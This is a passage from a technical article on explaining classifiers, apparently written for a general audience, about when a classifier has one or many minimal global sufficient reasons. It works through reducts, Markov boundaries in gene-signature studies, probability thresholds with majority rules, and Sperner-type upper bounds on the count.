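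Ordyniak and colleagues use "global contrastive explanation" differently, to mean a rule that guarantees an input will *not* receive a given class. With two classes, this is a rule for the other class, so the three refusal rules in the earlier table are the minimal global contrastive explanations for approval in their sense.

### Reading a published count

The same classifier can have very different numbers of explanations depending on the definition:

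| Subset-minimal explanation | Loan rule | Strict majority of 21 features |
|---|---|---|
| Global sufficient reason | 1 | 1 |
| Local sufficient reason for the all-yes input | 3 | 352,716 |
| Rule that fixes values, both classes together | 6 | 705,432 |
| Global contrastive reason | 3 | 352,716 |

The meaning of a count depends on whether each explanation is a set of features or a set of feature values, and on whether it applies to one input, one class or every input. Audemard and colleagues' exponential counts concern one input, and Chandra and Markowsky's bounds concern rules for one class. Neither conflicts with the uniqueness theorem, which concerns sets of features that determine the answer for every input.

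## What changes when some inputs cannot occur

A classifier can have several minimal global reasons when some of the inputs that the two uniqueness proofs rely on cannot occur. This is true even if the features must determine the classifier's answer with certainty.

The simplest case has two features that are always equal. Suppose a bank asks whether an applicant earns at least $36,000 a year and whether they earn at least $3,000 a month on average. The answers always match, so only (0,0) and (1,1) can occur. If the classifier approves exactly the applicants who earn that much, either feature alone determines the decision. Both {1} and {2} are therefore minimal global reasons, but their overlap, the empty set, is not a reason.

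A hybrid of the two applicants takes one answer from each, which gives (0,1) or (1,0). Neither input can occur, so the hybrid argument no longer applies. The walk from (0,0) to (1,1) must pass through one of these inputs, so it fails too.

The support is the set of inputs that can occur. On a restricted support, S is a global sufficient reason if any two inputs in the support with the same values on S receive the same class. The original definition, which swaps values between inputs, is no longer equivalent, because a swap can produce an input outside the support. Keeping the original definition would not restore uniqueness. If the only applicants under the three-condition loan rule are (1,1,1) and (0,0,0), every pair of features passes the swap test and no single feature does, so each of the three pairs is minimal.

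Gaps in the support often arise because many programs store a category as several yes/no features, exactly one of which is yes. Suppose a bank stores work status this way, as employed, self-employed, student or retired, and its classifier approves the employed and the self-employed. The pair {employed, self-employed} determines every decision, because a no to both means the applicant is a student or retired. The pair {student, retired} also determines every decision. These two minimal explanations share no features.

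A minimal reason can even include a feature the classifier does not use. The bank's program may use only the yearly income figure, but the monthly figure still determines every decision. Any set that is sufficient on the full space stays sufficient on a smaller support, but it may no longer be minimal, and sets that were not sufficient before may become sufficient.

### Reducts, the core and discernibility sets

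Rough set theory, a branch of data analysis, describes this situation using a table with one row per object, a column for each feature and a column for the decision. A reduct is a subset-minimal set of features that determines the decision in the table, and the core is the set of features common to all reducts. *Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples* (Tran, 2026) defines both for single tables and for whole populations. If the rows are the inputs in the support and the decision column holds a classifier's answers, the reducts are exactly the minimal global sufficient reasons.

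The discernibility set of two rows with different decisions is the set of features on which they differ. A set S of features is insufficient exactly when two such rows agree on every feature in S, which means that S contains nothing from their discernibility set. So S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every discernibility set. The reducts are the minimal sufficient sets.

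A feature belongs to the core exactly when it forms a discernibility set by itself. If two rows with different decisions differ only in income, every sufficient set has to include income. If no such rows exist, every discernibility set contains some feature other than income, so the other features together are sufficient and contain a reduct without income. The classifier depends on every core feature, because changing that feature alone changes the class of some possible input.

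Suppose nobody who meets exactly one of the bank's three loan conditions ever applies. The support then contains the four approved applicants and one refused applicant, (0,0,0). The approved applicants differ from (0,0,0) on {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. At least two features are needed to include one from each of these sets, and any two are enough. The loan rule, which had one global reason with three features on the full space, therefore has three reasons with two features each on this support, and its core is empty.

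These shorter explanations hold only as long as the excluded inputs never occur. On this support, everyone with a high income or low debt gets a loan, so {1,2} determines every decision. If an applicant with values (1,0,0) then appeared, the bank would refuse them, although it approves (1,0,1). These two applicants have the same values for features 1 and 2, so {1,2} would no longer be sufficient. An explanation carries this risk if it depends on which applicants happen to be in a dataset, but not if it depends on a logical constraint, such as the match between yearly and monthly income.

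### A table with six reducts

The following table has six yes/no features and four possible inputs.

| Input | Class | Features on which it differs from 000000 |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 0 | none |
| 110000 | 1 | {1,2} |
| 011100 | 1 | {2,3,4} |
| 000111 | 1 | {4,5,6} |

Only one row has class 0, so the discernibility sets are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. Every reduct must contain feature 1 or feature 2, because of {1,2}.

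- If a reduct contains feature 2, it already meets {1,2} and {2,3,4}. It needs one more feature, from {4,5,6}. This gives {2,4}, {2,5} and {2,6}.
- If it doesn't contain feature 2, it must contain feature 1, and it needs feature 3 or 4 to meet {2,3,4}. Feature 4 also meets {4,5,6}, which gives {1,4}. With feature 3 instead of 4, it still needs 5 or 6, which gives {1,3,5} and {1,3,6}.

The table therefore has six reducts. Four have two features and two have three, so the reducts of one table can differ in size. The core is empty because some reducts, such as {2,5} and {1,4}, have no feature in common. Yet each of the six features appears in at least one reduct.

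These are the same three sets as in the faulty example from *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. That list is impossible on the full input space but consistent when only four inputs are possible. The four sets that tied for smallest in that example are the four smallest reducts here.

One of the many classifiers that fit the table returns 1 when at least two features are 1. On the full space it depends on all six features, so its only global reason contains all of them. If only the four inputs in the table can occur, the same classifier has six minimal reasons, each with at most three features, so the explanations are shorter but no longer unique.

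On the full space, the order in which a program tries to delete features does not affect which ones remain, but here it does. On these four inputs, trying to delete the features in order from 1 to 6 leaves {2,6}, while going from 6 to 1 leaves {1,4}. So two correct programs can return explanations of the same classifier that share no features.

### Any antichain can occur

No reduct contains another, so the reducts of a table form an antichain. Conversely, any non-empty antichain of feature sets is the family of reducts of some table.

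For the antichain that consists of {3} and {1,2}, the minimal sets that share a feature with both are {1,3} and {2,3}. The corresponding table has the all-zero row 000 in class 0. For each minimal set, it also has a row in class 1 with ones on exactly the features in that set, which gives 101 and 011. The discernibility sets are {1,3} and {2,3}, so the reducts are {3} and {1,2}, as required.

The same construction works in general. Let the K-sets be the desired reducts, and let the E-sets be the minimal sets that intersect every K-set. The table's discernibility sets are the E-sets. Every K-set intersects every E-set by definition, so each K-set is sufficient. It remains to show that every sufficient set contains a K-set.

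Suppose some set S meets every E-set but contains no K-set. Then each K-set has a feature outside S. Taking one such feature from each K-set gives a set that meets every K-set and so contains an E-set. That E-set lies entirely outside S, which contradicts the assumption that S meets every E-set. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly those that contain a K-set, and the minimal ones are the K-sets.

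Certainty alone puts no limit on the pattern of explanations beyond the rule that none contains another. The number of reducts can easily grow exponentially with the number of features. If a classifier depends on ten features, the data includes an exact copy of each, and every combination of values of the originals can occur, then a reduct uses either the original or the copy of each feature, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 reducts.

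Database theorists study the same structure in the form of keys. A key is a set of columns whose combination of values identifies each row uniquely. In a staff register, the staff number might be a minimal key, and name and date of birth together might be another. Tran notes that the minimal keys of a table form an antichain, and that every antichain is the set of minimal keys of some table.

Keys are the reducts one gets when every row has its own decision, so every pair of rows matters. A small change adapts the six-reduct table to this case. Write the ones in the third row as twos and those in the fourth row as threes:

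000000, 110000, 022200, 000333.

Any two of the last three rows now differ on every feature where either is nonzero. Their discernibility set contains both rows' original sets, so it adds no new requirement. The six reducts are now the six minimal keys.

### Full support restores uniqueness

The number of minimal reasons doesn't always rise as inputs become impossible. Tran builds a small population in which one additional input changes the answer. The classifier in the table below fits that construction. It returns 1 when feature 1 is 1 and features 2 and 3 are not both 1.

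| Possible inputs | Minimal global reasons |
|---|---|
| 000, 001, 100 | {1} |
| 000, 001, 100, 111 | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| all eight | {1,2,3} |

With three possible inputs, feature 1 alone separates the classes. If the input 111 is also possible, a reason needs feature 2 or feature 3 as well, because 111 has class 0 and differs from 100 on {2,3}. When all eight inputs are possible, changing any single feature can change the class, so only the full set of features is sufficient. Adding an input can add discernibility sets but never removes any, so the number of sufficient sets can fall but never rise. The number of minimal sufficient sets can rise or fall.

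Tran proves that if the support contains every combination of feature values, there is exactly one reduct, and it equals the core. It consists of the features that can each change the answer on their own. He calls this result folklore for Boolean functions and proves it using the walk described earlier.

Full support guarantees a unique reduct but is not necessary for one. Suppose every loan applicant with low debt also has a clean record, so that (1,1,0) and (0,1,0) cannot occur. Changing any one of the three features alone can still change the decision. Income separates (1,0,1) from (0,0,1), debt separates (0,1,1) from (0,0,1), and the repayment record separates (1,0,1) from (1,0,0). All three features are therefore in the core, so the only reduct is {1,2,3}.

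In general, there is one reduct exactly when the core is sufficient. The walk still works if any two inputs in the support are joined by a route that stays inside the support and changes each differing feature once, so many gaps in the support leave the reduct unique. The support without (1,1,0) and (0,1,0) has such routes, but the support {(0,0), (1,1)} doesn't.

Tran also computed the reducts of seven public datasets. Six contain every combination of feature values, and each has one reduct. The reduct contains all six features in a dataset of car evaluations, and three of six in one called monks-1. The seventh dataset lists finished tic-tac-toe boards. Each of a board's nine squares can hold a cross, a nought or nothing, which makes 19,683 combinations, but only 958 (4.9%) occur in the data. This dataset has nine reducts and an empty core. No two boards with different outcomes differ in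 just one square, so any eight squares determine the outcome.

The sample provides little evidence of how often real datasets have several reducts. Tran started with 20 candidate datasets and excluded 13, including five with more than 15 features and another six in which identical rows had different labels, so that no set of features determined the label. Conflicting labels do not occur when the decision column holds a classifier's answers, since a classifier always gives identical inputs the same class. However, most tables with many features cannot realistically include every combination of feature values. With 30 yes/no features, a million different rows cover less than 0.1% of the combinations.

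### Certainty on a dataset

This affects a claim in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Bassan and colleagues require the features to settle the answer with probability at least δ. They state that when δ = 1 there is exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient reason, and they cite the uniqueness theorem for the full input space. But their definitions are more general than that theorem, because they allow any distribution over the inputs, including an empirical one that gives probability only to the rows of a fixed dataset.

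At δ = 1, a set of features has to determine the answer only for inputs with positive probability. If every input has positive probability, this matches the strict definition on the full space, and the claim is correct. The claim can fail on an empirical dataset. For example, if each row of the six-reduct table has probability ¼, all six reducts are minimal explanations at δ = 1.

The exception matters because Bassan and colleagues rely on empirical distributions for one of their main results, a polynomial-time method for finding a subset-minimal global explanation of any model that runs in polynomial time. That result doesn't require uniqueness, so it still holds. But a user who applies the method to a dataset at δ = 1 can't assume that the returned set is the only subset-minimal explanation.

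If discrete features are independent and each of their values has positive probability, every combination of values has positive probability too, so the support is complete. Several minimal reasons can therefore arise at δ = 1 only when features depend on each other, as copies and categories do. Bassan and colleagues point out that empirical distributions can contain complex dependencies.

### Markov boundaries

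Statisticians face the same problem when they predict an outcome that the features may not fully determine. A Markov blanket of an outcome is a set of variables that, once known, leaves the other variables with no further information to add about the outcome. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket with no smaller blanket inside it.

Tran shows that when the features determine the outcome, the Markov boundaries are exactly the reducts. Given all the features, the outcome has probability 0 or 1. A Markov blanket preserves that probability, so it also determines the outcome. Conversely, if a set of features determines the outcome, the other features add no information about it, so the set is a blanket.

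The intersection property guarantees that there is only one boundary. Let X, Y and Z be groups of variables, and suppose we already know Z. The property requires that if X adds no information once we also know Y, and Y adds none once we also know X, then X and Y together add no information beyond Z.

This property replaces the hybrid input in the earlier argument. If A and B are both blankets, the features only in B add no information about the outcome once A is known, and vice versa. The property implies that neither group adds information to A ∩ B, so the overlap is also a blanket. Distributions that give every combination of values positive probability have the property. Two copies of an informative feature violate it, because each copy makes the other unnecessary but the outcome depends on the value they share.

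The ambiguity can also arise between features that aren't exact copies. Suppose two genes, A and B, each have a low, medium or high activity level, and B is low exactly when A is low. When A is medium or high, B can be either medium or high, so neither gene determines the other. If a disease depends only on whether A is low, either gene alone is enough to predict it. The ambiguity again arises because some combinations, such as low A with high B, are impossible.

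Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, describe a network of this general kind, in which {A, C} and {B, C} are both Markov boundaries. Gene A affects the disease directly, while B is only associated with it. A researcher who finds only {B, C} has an excellent predictor but misses a cause. More data won't help, because both sets remain boundaries even in an infinite sample.

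### How many gene signatures there are

A molecular signature is a model that predicts a disease or its course from measurements such as gene activity. Researchers had long noticed that different methods, or different samples of patients, produced different signatures that seemed to predict equally well. Some attributed this to small samples, others to redundancy in the biology. Statnikov and Aliferis prove that the gene sets with maximal predictive power and no redundant genes are exactly the Markov boundaries, and they use this result to search for all such sets.

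The TIE* algorithm first finds one boundary with an existing method. It then removes some genes from the data and runs the method again. If the new set predicts as well as the first boundary, TIE* adds it to the list. It repeats this until it has no more removals to try.

They tested it on a simulated dataset with 72 known boundaries, which Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) had designed, in *TIED*, to have many. Lytkin, McVoy and colleagues (2011) explain the number in *Expanding the Understanding of Biases in Development of Clinical-Grade Molecular Signatures*. Every boundary contains gene 10 and one gene from each of four groups, which have 4, 2, 3 and 3 members, so there are 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 boundaries. Gene 10 is thus the core, and every other useful gene has at least one substitute.

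TIE* recovered all 72 sets, both with 30 variables and with 1,000. A simpler method, which deletes every gene it has already used before searching again, found only one. Every set contains gene 10, so there were none left to find once the method had deleted that gene. Lytkin and colleagues also tried a published method based on factor analysis. It returned a single set of 30 genes, 22 of which had no association with the outcome, and missed the group of four altogether.

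Statnikov and Aliferis then used data simulated to resemble real gene measurements, with between 300 and 30,000 samples. The number of signatures fell at first as the sample size grew, which suggests that small samples had made some unequal sets look equal. From 4,500 samples onwards, it stopped falling and stayed between 160 and 644. Some of these signatures contained others, and removing the larger ones left between 53 and 279, which the paper calls non-reducible.

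This is good evidence that multiplicity doesn't vanish with more data, at least in a realistic model of gene activity, but weaker evidence for any particular count. All the samples came from the same simulated distribution, so the true number of boundaries never changed. The variation from 53 to 279 must come from errors in the statistical tests or in the search.

Counts on real data are larger still:

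| | Respiratory viral infection | Candidemia, a bloodstream infection |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in the dataset | 112, from people | 72, from mice |
| Signatures found by TIE* | 3,473 | 2,922 |
| Average genes per signature | 11 | 14 |
| Different genes across all signatures | 57 | 65 |
| Average accuracy on test data (AUC) | 0.92 | 0.996 |

Lytkin and colleagues report these results. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random infected case than to a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the viral infections, the test data came from a separate study, and 95% of the signatures did about as well on it as an earlier 30-gene signature.

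No gene appeared in every viral signature, so the list has an empty core. The two most common genes were each in 73% of the signatures. The Candidemia signatures shared no gene with an 82-gene signature that another group had published from the same data. That signature was far from minimal, since three of its gene measurements predicted just as well as all 82.

These thousands of signatures are probably not all true Markov boundaries, because the datasets are small and the simulations showed that small samples inflate the count. The test results do support the claim that many of the sets are useful predictors. The counts also concern a disease, whose relation to the genes researchers have to estimate. For a fixed classifier on a fixed dataset, one can check directly whether a set is sufficient. The answer is uncertain only if the dataset represents a larger population, because a sample may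 lack the inputs that would show a set is insufficient.

Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, compared methods on 15 datasets and reported that distributions with several Markov boundaries are common in practice. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, introduced an alternative to TIE* that found similar solutions and was often orders of magnitude faster.

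Borboudakis and Tsamardinos also propose clearer names for the roles a feature can play. An indispensable feature belongs to every solution, and a replaceable one belongs to some but not all. A redundant feature carries information about the outcome but belongs to no solution. In an older classification, a feature is strongly relevant if it adds information even when all the others are known. If every useful feature has a copy, no feature is strongly relevant, even though prediction requires some of them.

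They equate strongly relevant features with indispensable ones, which is right if every subset-minimal set counts as a solution. But their formal definition admits only the smallest sets, so the two can differ. In the table with reducts {3} and {1,2}, the only smallest solution is {3}, so feature 3 counts as indispensable even though {1,2} determines the class without it. In the six-reduct table, the same definition makes feature 3 redundant, because it appears only in the two reducts with three features.

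## How a probability threshold produces exponentially many

A classifier can have multiple minimal global reasons when some inputs are impossible. It can also have many when every input is possible, if the chosen features only have to determine the classifier's output with a probability of, say, 0.9. For some classifiers and thresholds, the number of these reasons grows exponentially with the number of features.

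### Why researchers relax certainty

Strict global reasons often include nearly every feature, because they must hold even for very unlikely inputs. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) report a similar objection, that strict reasons for single decisions are too "rigid" for practical use.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proposed a weaker condition for explaining single decisions. A set of features S passes if the answer stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in S keep their input values and all the others are chosen at random. The full set of features passes for every δ, and at δ = 0 even the empty set passes. For values of δ between 0 and 1, the reader can trade some certainty for a shorter explanation.

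### The agreement score

The global version averages this probability over all inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues draw an input x at random, then draw a second input z at random from those with the same values as x on S. The agreement score v(S) is the probability that the two receive the same class:

v(S) = Pr[f(z) = f(x)], where z_S = x_S.

S is a global δ-sufficient reason if v(S) is at least δ. Koriche and Bounia use the same score under the name "global relevance".

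The values on S divide the inputs into groups. Suppose there are two classes, and an input from one of these groups has class 1 with probability p. Two inputs drawn independently from the group both have class 1 with probability p² and both have class 0 with probability (1−p)², so they have the same class with probability p² + (1−p)². The score v(S) is the average of this probability over all groups, weighted by how likely each group is. With more classes, the probability for each group is the sum of the squared class probabilities. Programs that build decision trees often use one minus this sum, called the Gini impurity, to choose which feature to test next.

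The score can be lower than the accuracy of the best guess from the values on S alone, which is the more common class in the group. If p = 0.9, that guess is right 90% of the time, but the agreement is only 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. In general, 1 − v(S) is between one and two times the error rate of the best guess, so a score of 0.95 means that the best guess is wrong for between 2.5% and 5% of inputs.

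For the loan rule, suppose all eight applicants are equally likely. By symmetry, the score depends only on how many features S contains.

| Features in S | Chance of approval within each group | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 for everyone | 0.5 |
| one | 3/4 after a yes, 1/4 after a no | 0.625 |
| two | 1 after two yeses, 0 after two noes, 1/2 if the answers differ | 0.75 |
| three | 1 or 0 | 1 |

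The minimal reasons at each threshold follow directly:

| Threshold | Minimal global δ-sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| δ up to 0.5 | the empty set |
| above 0.5, up to 0.625 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| above 0.625, up to 0.75 | {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} |
| above 0.75 | {1,2,3} |

On the full input space, the loan rule has one global reason when the answer must be certain and three when δ is above 0.5 and at most 0.75. Relaxing the guarantee slightly, to δ = 0.9, changes nothing here because the explanation still needs all three features.

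The scores also depend on how common each kind of applicant is. Suppose 90% of applicants have a clean record, income and debt are still even splits, and the three features are independent. If the answers on income and debt differ, the record determines the decision, so two applicants from the same group get the same decision with probability 0.82. This raises v({1,2}) to 0.91, while the other two pairs still score 0.75. At δ = 0.9 the only minimal reason is now {1,2}, although the classifier has not changed.

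### Adding a feature never lowers the score

Bassan and colleagues prove that v(S) never falls when S gains a feature. To see why, take one group of inputs and a new yes/no feature that splits it in two. A fraction a of the group answers yes and has class 1 with probability p₁. The rest answer no and have class 1 with probability p₀. The group as a whole has class 1 with probability a·p₁ + (1−a)·p₀. Subtracting the group's agreement before the split from the average agreement after it leaves

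2a(1−a)(p₁ − p₀)².

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the feature is constant within the group or makes no difference to the chance of class 1. In the loan rule, high-income applicants have a 3/4 chance of approval. Splitting them by debt gives chances of 1 and 1/2, so their agreement rises by 2 × ½ × ½ × (½)² = 0.125, from 0.625 to 0.75.

The argument doesn't assume that the features are independent, so it works for any distribution, including the rows of a dataset. Bassan and colleagues extend it to features with many values, continuous features and any number of classes.

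It follows that any set containing a global δ-sufficient reason is also a global δ-sufficient reason. So, as under certainty, checking that a reason is subset-minimal only requires removing each feature on its own.

For a single decision, fixing another feature can lower the probability that the class stays the same. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns 1 when x1 or x2 is 1, with all four inputs equally likely. The input (0,1) has class 1. If nothing is fixed, a random input has the same class with probability 3/4. Fixing x1 at 0 lowers this to 1/2, because the class then depends only on x2. So at δ = 0.75, the empty set is a sufficient reason for this input, but {1} is not.

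The average over inputs still rises, because other inputs gain more than this one loses:

| Input | Class | Probability of the same class, nothing fixed | With x1 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

In an example from Arenas and colleagues, such a fall causes the deletion method to miss a smaller explanation. Their decision tree returns 0 when exactly two of its three features are 1, and otherwise returns 1. For the input (1,1,1), fixing any one or any two features keeps the answer with probability 1/2. Fixing none keeps it with probability 5/8, since five of the eight inputs have class 1. With a threshold of 5/8, the deletion method starts from all three features and stops there because it can't remove any one of them, although the empty set also passes. The global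 scores of the same tree rise with each added feature, from 0.531 for the empty set to 0.5625, 0.625 and 1.

### Majority rules have exponentially many minimal reasons

The loan rule is a majority rule on three features. Bassan and colleagues use larger majority rules to prove that some classifiers have on the order of 2^n/√n subset-minimal global δ-sufficient reasons (their Proposition 1). Suppose there are n = 2k + 1 yes/no features, all inputs are equally likely, and the classifier returns 1 when at least k + 1 features are 1. The proof has three steps.

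1. **The score depends only on the size of S.** Reordering the features changes neither the majority rule nor the distribution, so any two sets of the same size have the same score.
2. **The score rises with every added feature.** Suppose S does not contain feature t. The other 2k features, which include all of S, can split evenly into k ones and k zeros. Consider the group of inputs that take their values on S from such a split. In this group, feature t sometimes decides the answer. Changing t from 0 to 1 can never turn a class 1 input into a class 0 input, so class 1 is strictly more likely when t = 1 than when t = 0. By the formula above, the group's agreement rises. No group's agreement falls, so v rises.
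3. **A threshold between two sizes makes all sets of the larger size minimal.** Choose δ above the score of sets with k features and no higher than the score of sets with k + 1. Every set of k + 1 features then passes, and every smaller set fails. The minimal reasons are exactly the sets of k + 1 features.

There are C(n, k+1) = C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) such sets, the same as the number of minimal local reasons for the all-yes input under this rule. This is the largest number possible for n features, because no minimal reason contains another.

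The published proof is less rigorous than this. It gives any two sets of features the same score, which is true only if they have the same size, and it doesn't prove its claim that the score rises. Both gaps are easy to fill, so the proposition still holds.

For larger n, computing v group by group is slow, but a formula from Koriche and Bounia gives the score directly when the features are independent. Write yes as 1 and no as −1, and do the same for approval and refusal. The loan rule then becomes

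f = ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3.

Every two-class classifier on yes/no features equals a sum of this kind, called its Fourier expansion. If all inputs are equally likely, v(S) is ½ plus half the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in S, including any constant term. For {1,2}, those terms are ½x1 and ½x2, whose squared coefficients add up to ½, so v = ½ + ¼ = 0.75, as before.

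This gives another proof of the second step, because in a majority rule each feature has its own term with a nonzero coefficient. Adding a feature adds that term, which raises the score. For 21 features, the formula gives 0.661 for sets of ten and 0.679 for sets of eleven. The threshold δ = 2/3 falls between these scores, so that classifier has 352,716 minimal reasons with eleven features each.

Some classifiers have only one minimal reason at any δ above 0.5. Koriche and Bounia test their algorithm on one such type, parity classifiers, whose answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain features is odd or even. If all inputs are equally likely, knowing all but one of those features still leaves both answers equally likely. The score therefore stays at 0.5 until S contains all of them, then jumps to 1.

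### The count at high thresholds

The proof uses a δ chosen to suit the classifier, so it doesn't show whether the count stays large at thresholds a user would want, such as 0.95. The figures in this subsection are new calculations, not results from Bassan and colleagues' paper. They apply the definition of v to majority rules with uniform inputs.

Suppose S contains m of the n features. The two inputs x and z then share m values, and their other values are independent. The number of ones in x and the number of ones in z have a correlation of m/n. For large n, the two numbers behave like normally distributed variables, and the chance that both fall on the same side of their mean is

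v(S) ≈ 1/2 + arcsin(m/n)/π.

The number of sets of size m is largest when m is about n/2. The arcsine of 1/2 is π/6, so these sets score about 2/3, and the count is therefore largest near δ = 2/3. This is a weak guarantee because two random inputs agree half the time even if they share no features. Someone who knows half of an input's features can guess its class correctly only about 75% of the time.

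With 101 features, the exact counts are as follows.

| Threshold δ | Features in each minimal reason | Number of minimal reasons |
|---|---|---|
| above about 0.960 | 101 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.93 | 99 | 5,050 |
| 0.92 | 98 | 166,650 |
| 0.90 | 96 | 79,208,745 |
| 2/3 | 51 | about 2 × 10^29 |

The first row can be checked by hand. If S contains 100 of the 101 features, the last feature matters only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens for about 8.0% of inputs. Predictions agree half the time on those inputs and always on the rest, so v = 1 − 0.080/2 = 0.960. Any higher threshold requires the full set.

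The count therefore falls steeply as δ approaches 1, but it is large over a wide range of thresholds. This classifier has at least 79 million minimal reasons for every δ from 0.52 to 0.90.

Majority rules with fewer features drop to a single minimal reason at a lower δ. With 21 features, the full set is the only minimal reason for every δ above 0.912. At δ = 0.95, a majority rule needs at least 65 features to have more than one minimal reason.

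At a fixed threshold, the count still grows exponentially. For δ = 0.95, the approximation gives m/n = sin(0.45π) ≈ 0.988, so a minimal reason omits about 1.2% of the features. The number of ways to choose which features to omit grows roughly as 2^(0.096n), doubling with about every ten features added. With 1,001 features, there are about 2 × 10^27 minimal reasons.

Although there are exponentially many of these reasons, at δ = 0.95 any two of them share nearly all their features, and all are too long for a person to use. Near δ = 2/3, they can differ almost completely. For example, with 101 features, two minimal reasons of 51 features each may share only one.

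Majority rules prove that a classifier can have exponentially many minimal reasons, even at a high threshold, but they don't show how often trained classifiers do. Trained classifiers rarely treat all their features alike, and real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed.

### What the average hides

An explanation can have a high average score and still work badly for some inputs. At δ = 0.75, {1,2} is a global reason for the loan rule. For the half of applicants whose answers on income and debt match, those answers determine the decision. For the other half, the decision depends on the repayment record, so the chance of the same decision is only 50%.

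The explanation fails different applicants depending on which minimal reason the program prints. For the applicant (1,1,0), {1,2} guarantees approval, while {1,3} and {2,3} each leave a 50% chance of refusal. Likewise, for every applicant whose three answers are not all alike, one pair settles the decision and the other two leave it open. All three pairs settle it only for the two applicants who answered all yes or all no.

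A higher threshold limits how many inputs can have a low local probability. If v(S) is at least 0.95, no more than 10% of inputs can have a local probability of 50% or less, because each such input is at least 0.5 short of 1 and the average shortfall is at most 0.05. The 101-feature majority rule comes close to this limit at δ = 0.95, where each minimal reason leaves 8% of inputs with a local probability of 50%.

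The affected inputs may also belong mostly to one class. In a group where 90% of inputs have class 1, the local probability is 0.9 for those inputs and 0.1 for the rest. The common class has more weight in the average because it has more members.

This effect is strongest when one class is rare. If 95% of inputs share a class, the empty set scores 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. At any threshold up to 0.905, it is the only minimal reason, since every other set contains it. If about 97.4% of inputs share a class, the empty set meets even a threshold of δ = 0.95.

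If a fraud detector flags 1% of transactions, two random transactions get the same answer with probability 0.9802. This is the empty set's score, so at δ = 0.95 the unique minimal global reason contains no features. That result is correct by the definition, but it doesn't explain why the detector flags a transaction. A random transaction has only a 1% chance of getting the same answer as a flagged one.

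The nine datasets on which Koriche and Bounia tested the greedy method include a case of this kind. The classifiers were neural networks, and the features were yes/no tests, treated as independent. For each network, Koriche and Bounia also computed the best score that any set of a given size could reach. With five features, the best scores ranged from 0.751 for tic-tac-toe boards to 0.953 for a dataset about a bank's marketing calls, the only one of the nine to reach 0.95.

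However, its features are not unusually informative. Koriche and Bounia report that its classes are strongly imbalanced and that most of the sum of squared coefficients in the network's Fourier expansion comes from the constant term, so the empty set scores above 0.75. Going from the best three features to the best five raised the score only from 0.949 to 0.953, compared with 0.842 to 0.925 on a diabetes dataset. The same δ can therefore be easier to meet for one classifier than for another, and comparing v(S) with the score of the empty set shows how much the chosen features contribute.

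## How large the count can get, and what keeps it small

A classifier with n features has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) minimal global reasons. No minimal reason contains another, so they form an antichain, and Sperner's theorem (1928) limits an antichain of subsets of n items to that many members. For large n, the limit is about 2^n / √(πn/2).

### Proof of the ceiling

The shortest proof counts the n! orderings of n features. An ordering begins with a set S of k features if those features fill its first k places. The features in S can appear in k! orders and the rest in (n−k)! orders, so k!(n−k)! orderings begin with S.

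No ordering can begin with two members of the same antichain, because the smaller set would lie inside the larger one. Each ordering therefore counts for at most one member, so the numbers k!(n−k)!, added up over all members, come to at most n!. Dividing by n! gives

sum of 1/C(n, k) over all members ≤ 1,

where k is the size of each member. Mathematicians know this as the LYM inequality, after Lubell, Yamamoto and Meshalkin. C(n, k) is largest at k = ⌊n/2⌋, so every member adds at least 1/C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) to the sum. There can be at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) members before the sum exceeds 1.

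For the loan rule at δ = 0.75, each of the three minimal pairs adds 1/3, so the sum is exactly 1. The table with six reducts is further from its limit. Its four pairs add 1/15 each and its two triples add 1/20 each, for a total of about 0.37.

| Features | All subsets | Most minimal reasons | Most with five features or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 | 15,504 |
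| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 155,117,520 | 142,506 |

The proof doesn't use probabilities, so the ceiling also applies when the answer must be certain and some inputs are impossible. Some tables reach the ceiling in that case, because any non-empty antichain is the family of reducts of some table. Under a probability threshold, Bassan and colleagues show that majority rules reach it for odd n. The same argument works for even n with a classifier that returns 1 when at least half the features are 1. No lower ceiling holds for all classifiers, but several conditions lower it for particular ones.

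### Short explanations

The count can reach the ceiling only if every minimal reason contains about half the features. With 30 features, each reason would contain 15, which is more than most people can use.

Minimal reasons with at most s features, where s is no more than n/2, still form an antichain. For every size k up to s, C(n, k) is at most C(n, s), so each reason adds at least 1/C(n, s) to the sum, and there can be at most C(n, s) of them. The last column of the table gives this limit for s = 5.

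The same limit applies if every minimal reason omits at most s features, because C(n, n−s) = C(n, s). This is why the count for majority rules falls steeply at high thresholds, where each minimal reason omits only a few features.

A small dataset also keeps explanations short. If only the rows of a dataset can occur, and m of them are distinct, a minimal reason has at most m − 1 features at any threshold. If i is a feature of a minimal reason S, removing it lowers the score, so two rows must agree on the rest of S but differ on i. We can draw a line between those rows, label it i, and do the same for every other feature in S. Each line has a different label, and the rows it joins differ on only that feature of S. The lines therefore can't form a loop, because going around it would change a feature once and never change it back. At most m − 1 lines can join m rows without forming a loop, so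 S has at most m − 1 features.

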